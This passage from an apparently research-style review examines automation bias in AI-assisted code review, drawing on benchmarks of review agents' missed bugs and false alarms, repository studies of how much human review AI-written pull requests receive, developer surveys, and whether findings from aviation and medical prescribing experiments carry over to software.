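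Real pull requests are rarely that large, and half of those in the public part of CRBugBench changed 189 lines or fewer. But the tool also did badly on small examples. In a nine-file test of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, it reviewed four files and commented only on spelling.

The tool's output also varied between runs. It made no comments on one vulnerable web service at first, but made seven when Amro and Alalfi requested a second review, some about password fields and sanitizing user input. A single review that reports no problems may therefore be partly due to chance.

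These results are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities current tools miss. The October 2026 benchmark tested newer models in Copilot's command-line tool, where they could search the whole repository and run code. It covered bugs of all kinds, so we can't calculate how much vulnerability detection has improved.

### False alarms

CRBugBench can't measure the false-alarm rate because it checks only whether an agent found one known bug. The agent with Opus 5 made an average of 6.3 comments per pull request, most of which must have been about something other than the known bug. Those comments could have identified real bugs that nobody had recorded, expressed matters of taste, or been wrong.

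Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms directly. They showed five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 short programming tasks and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run the code. One version of the question asked only for yes or no, while another also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the results for MBPP, one of the three sets of tasks.

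| Model | Correct code rejected: yes or no only | Correct code rejected: explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: yes or no only | Faulty code accepted: explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 88% | 4% | Near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59% | 62% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 88% | 4% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 61% | 74% | 5% | 4% |

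Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct code and accept less faulty code, as a lower threshold for objecting would. The instructions put the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led the models to object. The request for a fix may have implied that the code was faulty.

The false objections would also take effort to check. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of them by the reason the model gave. Almost half (48%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or speed, which a reviewer could dismiss at a glance, were rare.

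If one function in ten were faulty and GPT-4o answered only yes or no, with the MBPP error rates above, about 77% of the functions it rejected would be correct. Only 0.6% of the functions it accepted would be faulty. Reviewers would therefore have many opportunities to follow a wrong objection (a commission error) and few to miss a fault because GPT-4o had missed it (an omission error).

These rates don't carry over to the agents in the 2026 benchmark. The models tested were older, the tasks were small, self-contained functions, and asking whether code meets a requirement differs from asking for a list of important problems. Some rejections may also have been reasonable if the written requirement was vague. Developers' reports suggest that false alarms are still common with current tools. In a survey at a large software company (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges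 and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*), 35% of respondents said they met inaccurate AI review comments at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time.

Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who described what amounts to a commission error. The developer said that an AI comment can look plausible but make no sense, and that people then change the code to match it and introduce a problem.

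### How much human review do repositories record?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. They found no recorded review for 61.4%. Only automated reviewers commented on another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

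In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. However, about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found much more human review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared pull requests merged in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those merged between October 2025 and June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those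 with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

The human review rate was far lower for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues treat these accounts as automated fleets. People reviewed about half of the accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point in the later period. Part of this drop came from changes in which repositories were active, since the rate fell only to about 40% in a fixed set of repositories.

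Bodkin and colleagues also counted reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines in human-reviewed pull requests. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. They see this as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention.

The rate of comments per line could also have fallen because contributors submitted more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its old level. The figures for code volume and comment rate cover different sets of pull requests, so the close match may be a coincidence. Fewer comments per line also needn't mean more missed bugs, because automated tools may now remove the small faults that reviewers used to point out.

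Newman and colleagues cite a study, apparently by He and colleagues (2026), of a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew with output, and AI review largely replaced human review. Workload seems to have caused this shift more than misplaced trust did. Without a count of missed bugs before and after the shift, we can't tell whether it made the code worse.

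### Why a silent approval or a merge is hard to interpret

A maintainer who reads a change, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it unread, so Duma and colleagues counted both as "no review". When only automated reviewers commented on a change, a person may or may not have looked at it too. About 84% of the AI-written pull requests had no recorded human participation, which is therefore an upper limit on the share that no person looked at.

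A recorded approval is only slightly more informative. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, people formally reviewed most ordinary pull requests but commented on particular lines in only 20% to 26% of them, so most approvals came without such comments. Even a comment can contain very little information, since Duma and colleagues count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

A merge does not show that the reviewer made an error, since most merged changes may contain no serious problem. Suppose that 1,000 pull requests merge after a clean automated report and 20 of them contain a serious bug. The other 980 involved no omission error, however carelessly people read them. If reviewers would have missed 12 of the 20 bugs without the aid, the aid can account for at most eight of the misses. Repository studies record neither the bugs nor what reviewers would have missed without the aid, so they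 can show where automation bias could occur but not how often it does.

### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most (61.1%) said they required more evidence for AI-written ones. If they were unsure about part of a change and had no time to verify it, 43.9% would usually block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. More respondents said that working through critical cases themselves convinces them to approve AI-written changes (55.2%) than human-written ones (28.5%), and they relied less on tests for AI-written changes.

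*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study by Cihan and colleagues of 4,335 pull requests from a period when an automated review tool was in use. Developers acted on many of the tool's comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

Some reviewers also worry that they check too little themselves. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers, 82% of whom had used AI to review code. Of those who answered the question, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Yet 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. These answers don't measure error rates, but both can be accurate, because an aid can raise the total number of bugs found while people search less themselves.

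In the same survey, 89% of those who had seen AI comments on pull requests said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Checking the comments protects against commission errors but doesn't catch bugs the tool missed.

### The gap between stated and observed scrutiny

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code, but repository records show little sign of it. Within the same projects, people take part in reviews of AI-written and human-written changes at almost the same rate, and they write fewer comments per line on both than they used to.

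Part of the gap may come from who answers surveys. Rahman and colleagues recruited some participants from the collection of repositories that Duma and colleagues analysed, but only wrote to people there who had posted at least one review comment, so someone who merges everything without commenting would not have received that invitation. Respondents may also describe the standard they think a reviewer should meet, or be thinking of a risky change rather than the routine ones that make up most of their work.

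Repository records also omit much of what reviewers do. The survey asked about activities such as running the code locally and thinking through critical cases, which a repository records only if the reviewer writes something about them. A repository also would not record the extra time that participants in the eye-tracking experiment spent on code labelled as AI-written.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers said that they now spend more effort verifying that pull requests address the right problem. But 47% said that they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said that this happens less often. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. Workload may help explain these results. A reviewer can want more evidence for each AI-written change and still examine each one less closely because there are so many more of them.

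## How far do findings from aviation and medicine apply to code review?

Automation bias very probably occurs in code review, because it has appeared in otherwise very different tasks. Its size in aviation or medicine is a poor guide to its size in code review. The findings on complexity are too inconsistent to apply to code review.

Automation bias exists in code review if wrong output from an aid causes reviewers to make more errors than they otherwise would. To estimate its size from studies in aviation and medicine, the conditions that determine the size would also have to be similar. Applying the findings on complexity would require a measure of complexity that means the same thing for a list of medicines and for a pull request.

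### Comparing mechanisms

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), describes one problem with applying results from one setting to another, called the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result carries over, we have to know that the two settings are alike in the ways that matter. But if we know that much about the second setting, we may already know the answer there and not need the result from the first. For example, an experiment on code review with an unaided control would show how far the cockpit results apply, but it would also make them unnecessary. Trott discusses Steel's book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* because research on language models faces similar problems.

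Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. A researcher works out the chain of causes in the well-studied setting, then compares only the steps where the other setting is most likely to differ. Late steps are especially informative because an earlier difference that matters should also show up there.

Doctors reason in a similar way when a patient is older or sicker than the people in a clinical trial. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* quotes influential proponents of evidence-based medicine, who advise doctors to use their understanding of the disease to judge whether the trial applies, but it questions whether such knowledge solves the problem. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that Steel's method is unlikely to help in typical economic and policy applications, which mostly try to predict what an intervention will do. Code review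 is an easier case in this respect because automated reviewers are already in use, so researchers can observe the later steps directly.

### From a missing flag to a missed problem

In an omission error, the aid flags nothing, so the person checks less and misses the problem. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* gives figures for each step in the prescribing experiment. It reports how many students opened the reference entry for the dangerous medicine, and how many missed the danger with and without opening it. The figures exclude interrupted scenarios, so the totals differ slightly from those of the full experiment.

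| | No aid | Aid silent about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 15.4% |
| Missed the danger, of those who opened it | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Missed the danger, of those who did not | 57.5% | 82.8% |
| Missed the danger overall | 47.1% | 77.1% |

The silent aid added 30 percentage points to the omission rate. If it had only made students open the entry less often, without changing the miss rates in the second and third rows, the overall rate would have risen by 7 points to 54%. This probably understates the effect of skipping the entry, because the students who stopped looking may have been the unsure ones who most needed it. But even if all of them had missed the danger, the overall rate would have been only about 69%, so at least 8 of the 30 points must have another cause. Students who would have skipped the entry in any case had to rely on what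 they knew, and they seem to have used that knowledge less when the aid was silent.

This limits Steel's shortcut. An eye tracker could show whether code reviewers read fewer unflagged lines after an automated review, which would be easier than counting the bugs they miss. But if reviewers behave like the students, some of the harm occurs without any visible drop in checking, and researchers would still have to count missed bugs to detect it.

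The log also shows that students checked medicines the aid had flagged far more often than those it had not. 48.9% opened the entry for a medicine that the aid had flagged by mistake, but only 15.4% opened the entry for a dangerous medicine that it had failed to flag.

Studies of code review have tested parts of this chain. The GPT-4 experiment found some evidence that flags attract attention, and reviewers find more bugs in the files they inspect first. But neither result shows how thoroughly people search code after an automated check has reported no problems.

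### Differences between the settings

A list of similarities is weak support for an analogy. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, which discusses when results in animals apply to people, describes the view that an analogy needs matching relations, not just matching features. For aviation, medicine and code review, the relevant relations are how each feature affects checking and errors.

| Feature | Earlier experiments | Code review | Likely effect in code review | Evidence for the effect |
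|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per item | One dangerous medicine per patient | Any number, including none | More omission errors, if reviewers stop after dealing with the flagged problems; little change in commission errors | Conjecture; a single correct comment did no detectable harm in one code review experiment |
| How common problems are | Every patient in the prescribing experiment, half the patients in the mammogram set | Probably a small share of changes | More omission errors; fewer commission errors per false flag, if reviewers learn to dismiss flags | Measured for omission in visual search; conjecture for code |
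| Independent check | A drug reference one click away | Tests and trial runs, for some claims | Fewer commission errors; more omission errors, if passing tests reassure reviewers | Maze studies measured a benefit of easy checks for commission; conjecture for omission |
| Time pressure | None in prescribing; ten seconds for half the pathology images | No countdown, but long queues | More of both errors | In pathology, more reliance but no measurable rise in harmful switches; conjecture for code |
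| Reversibility | Real doses and engine shutdowns can do immediate harm | Developers can usually undo a merge | More of both errors, with less harm from each | Conjecture |
| Written reasons | A mark, a label or a short warning | Often a paragraph and a proposed fix | Fewer commission errors if reviewers can check the reasons, more if the reasons are only persuasive; unclear for omission | Maze studies measured the benefit of checkable reasons; conjecture for the rest |
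| Shared blind spots | Mammogram software missed most of the cancers that readers found hard | The best agent missed more of the bugs that people had missed | More omission errors in total, but a smaller excess over unaided review; more commission errors if the same code misleads both | Measured for the overlap; conjecture for its effect on reviewers |

How much an independent check helps depends on the claim being checked. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that software is unusually easy to check by machine. A compiler can reject a type error, and an automated test can try cases no reviewer would think to list. A reviewer who doubts a flag can therefore often settle the matter by running the program, whereas a student who doubted a medication alert had to read and interpret a reference entry. But tests show only that the program works in the cases they cover,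 and AI-generated tests can repeat the code's mistaken assumptions. Jarmak also warns that a passing result can speed up approval even when the tests don't cover the risky part of a change. This would increase omission errors, but it remains a conjecture.

A reviewer gains less by catching an error that can be undone. In the invented example used earlier, a thorough search takes one hour and finds half of the remaining defects. If a missed defect takes 50 hours to deal with, searching is worthwhile when the chance of a defect is above 4%. If the team can undo the merge and the defect takes only five hours, the threshold rises to 40%, so a sensible reviewer would search less and miss more. The maze studies support part of this reasoning, since people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. But some mistakes in code are permanent, because undoing a merge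 doesn't recover deleted data or make a leaked password secret again.

An aid that fails on the same bugs as human reviewers causes them to miss few additional bugs, but it also adds little protection. Suppose that reviewers using an aid miss 80% of the bugs it doesn't flag. If they would have missed 50% of those bugs unaided, the excess omission rate, which measures automation bias, is 30 percentage points. If the bugs are so obscure that reviewers would have missed 75% of them anyway, the excess is only 5 points, even though they still miss 80% in total.

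### Applying the prescribing rates to code

Suppose that 100 pull requests contain one serious bug each. An automated reviewer flags 72 of the bugs and misses 28, the same share that the best agent missed in the October 2026 benchmark. Suppose also that code reviewers miss problems at the same rates as the medical students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues: 49.1% without an aid, 8.3% when the aid flags the problem, and 77.8% when it doesn't.

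Bugs missed with the aid: 72 × 8.3% + 28 × 77.8% ≈ 28

Bugs missed without it: 100 × 49.1% ≈ 49

If reviewers searched unflagged code as well as they do unaided, they would miss about 20 bugs per 100 (72 × 8.3% + 28 × 49.1%). On these figures, the aid prevents 21 missed bugs per 100 and would prevent 29 without automation bias.

Several of the assumptions fail in code review, and some of them change the result considerably.

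| Assumption | Why it fails | Result if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each item has one problem | A pull request can contain several bugs | With three bugs each, 62% of changes still contain at least one after aided review, instead of 28% |
| Every item has a problem | Most changes may have no serious bug | If one change in ten has a bug, reviewers miss about 3 bugs per 100 changes with the aid and 5 without it, and possibly more because bugs are rare |
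| People act on nearly every correct flag | Students had to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it, but a code reviewer can often ignore a comment | If reviewers ignore 30% of correct flags, they miss 43 bugs instead of 28 |
| The aid's misses are no harder than its catches | Review agents miss more of the bugs that people also miss | Automation bias adds about 4 to 8 missed bugs, depending on what carries over |
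| A missed problem comes with a false alert | An automated review can report no problems at all | Unknown |

(The figure for three bugs assumes that reviewers catch or miss each one independently.)

The fourth row shows why the size of the effect is hard to carry over to code review. Human reviewers had caught half of the benchmark's bugs before the merge. The best agent missed 20% of those and 36% of the rest, so out of 100 bugs it missed 10 that people had caught and 18 that they had not. People had therefore missed 64% of the bugs the agent missed, compared with 50% of all the bugs, though the 64% depends partly on how the researchers assembled the benchmark. Students in the prescribing experiment had a lower baseline, because every patient scenario appeared under every condition and the aid's misses were no harder than its catches.

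With a baseline of 64%, the students' results have at least three plausible translations:

| What stays the same as in the prescribing experiment | Miss rate for unflagged bugs | Extra bugs missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate when the aid is silent (77.8%) | 78% | 4 |
| The share of unaided catches that people lose (56%) | 84% | 6 |
| The excess omission rate (28.7 points) | 93% | 8 |

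We can't tell from the prescribing experiment which of these quantities should stay the same. The estimate varies by a factor of two even before we consider differences between medical students and programmers.

### The case for transfer

The best argument that these findings apply to code review is that aids increased omission errors in very different tasks. Students in a simulated cockpit, experienced mammogram readers and medical students all missed more problems when an aid failed to report them than people did without the aid. The tasks differed in the skill and equipment they required and in how many things people had to do at once, so code review would probably show the same effect.

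This argument has some support, because the association between less checking and more automation-bias errors has already carried over from aviation and process control to medicine. The log analysis of the prescribing experiment was the first to test it with medication alerts, and it found the same association. Its authors think this similarity across fields makes it more likely that their results apply to clinical decisions in general. One successful transfer doesn't guarantee another, but moving from monitoring a machine to prescribing medicines is arguably as large a step as moving from prescribing to reviewing code.

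Agreement between fields is weaker evidence than it looks if researchers tend to publish only experiments that found a bias. The review by Lyell and Coiera can't correct for this, because it included only studies in which people using automation made errors. Goddard and colleagues also caution that most of the research they reviewed found that decision support improved performance overall. The most widely applicable finding may therefore be that aids help on average but do harm when they are wrong.

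Code review also seems to have the attention pattern that would produce omission errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This would be more worrying if it applied to code review, where the equivalent is a clean report. The prescribing experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim, since false alerts added about twice as many errors as missing alerts did. But the students never saw a clean report for a patient with a real problem, so the experiment doesn't contradict it.

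### The case against transfer

The size of the effect varies too much within the older research to give a reliable estimate for code review. Across the main experiments, the excess omission rate ranges from about 5 to 38 percentage points, and the two mammogram comparisons give 5 and 25. Lyell and colleagues say that their own experiment can't be used to infer the rate or size of automation bias in real clinics, because these will vary with the user, the task and the accuracy of the aid. Results that don't establish the rate among practising doctors are unlikely to establish it among programmers.

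The participants and materials also make it uncertain how far the findings apply to code review. Most participants in the cockpit and prescribing experiments were students. More than half of the medical students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, whereas a code reviewer may have worked on the same program for years. Experiments on code review have used more professionals, but the tasks were small. The longest program in the GPT-4 experiment had 528 lines, so a developer could read all of it, which is often impossible with a real repository.

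Few of the older studies compared people using automation with an unaided control, and the experiments on wrong code suggestions did not measure what reviewers would have done without the suggestion. Similar acceptance rates for wrong recommendations in medicine and code could therefore reflect quite different amounts of bias.

The findings on complexity are the hardest to apply, because researchers have no common scale for it. Lyell and colleagues counted facts in a patient scenario. Bailey and Scerbo compared gauges with raw numbers, and other studies used expert gradings of difficulty or the number of steps needed to check an answer. None of these scales can be used to judge whether a 300-line pull request is more complex than a patient scenario with 17 relevant facts.

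The effect of complexity on automation bias may not be the same at every level of complexity. Complexity made no difference in the prescribing experiment, but *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* suggests that, if complexity does increase automation bias, both the simple and the complex scenarios may already have been above the level at which the bias appears. A simple code change might be below that level and a complex one above it, in which case complexity would affect automation bias in code review. This explanation is hard to test without a common scale of complexity, because a null result could always mean that both tasks were above the level or both below it.

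Harder displays made people worse at monitoring a flight simulator. Lyell and colleagues expected more complex scenarios to increase automation bias in prescribing too, but they did not. Developers later accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, a result closer to the flight simulations than to the prescribing experiment, even though code review looks more like prescribing. Overall similarity between two tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether findings on complexity will apply, and a better guide may be how complexity affects the work of checking.

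### How software papers use the older evidence

Recent papers on code review differ in how much they rely on other fields. Jarmak draws on several and often states the limits of doing so. For example, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that when automation does the routine work in industrial process control, operators handle only the rare emergencies but lose the practice that would have prepared them. Jarmak applies this argument to people who oversee coding agents, but calls the application "analogical rather than measured".

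Bainbridge's argument is about skill loss, not automation bias, but skill loss would affect measurements of the bias. If years of automated review made programmers worse at finding bugs unaided, a control group of such programmers would miss more bugs. The excess error rate would then shrink, even though the reviewers had become less capable.

Jarmak is similarly careful about the pathology experiment, noting that it does not establish that time pressure has the same effect in software review. But Jarmak also presents the experiment as showing that time pressure made errors more severe without making them more frequent, and it established neither point. Jarmak's suggestion to protect important decisions from impossible deadlines is reasonable, but the experiment gives it little support.

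Even findings from software research may not apply to code review. Jarmak describes a study by Barke and colleagues of 20 programmers who used AI suggestions while writing code. The programmers tended to check suggestions superficially when they already knew what they wanted to do, but compared more suggestions and rejected more when they were exploring a problem. Jarmak treats this difference as a hypothesis for reviewing the work of AI agents, because accepting one suggestion at a time differs from reviewing a long change across many files.

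Other papers rely mainly on evidence from software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the open problems for AI-assisted review. It and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* both cite a finding that reviewers with AI support report more minor issues but no additional serious ones. Both papers appear to cite the GPT-4 experiment, so their agreement is not independent evidence. That experiment is closer to current code review than cockpit studies are, but it does not establish the size of the bias.

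*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites general research on how people trust automation too much or too little, but notes that evidence is limited on how code reviewers turn such concerns into decisions. Its survey of 239 practitioners provides evidence about the reasons reviewers give, but not about how many errors they make.
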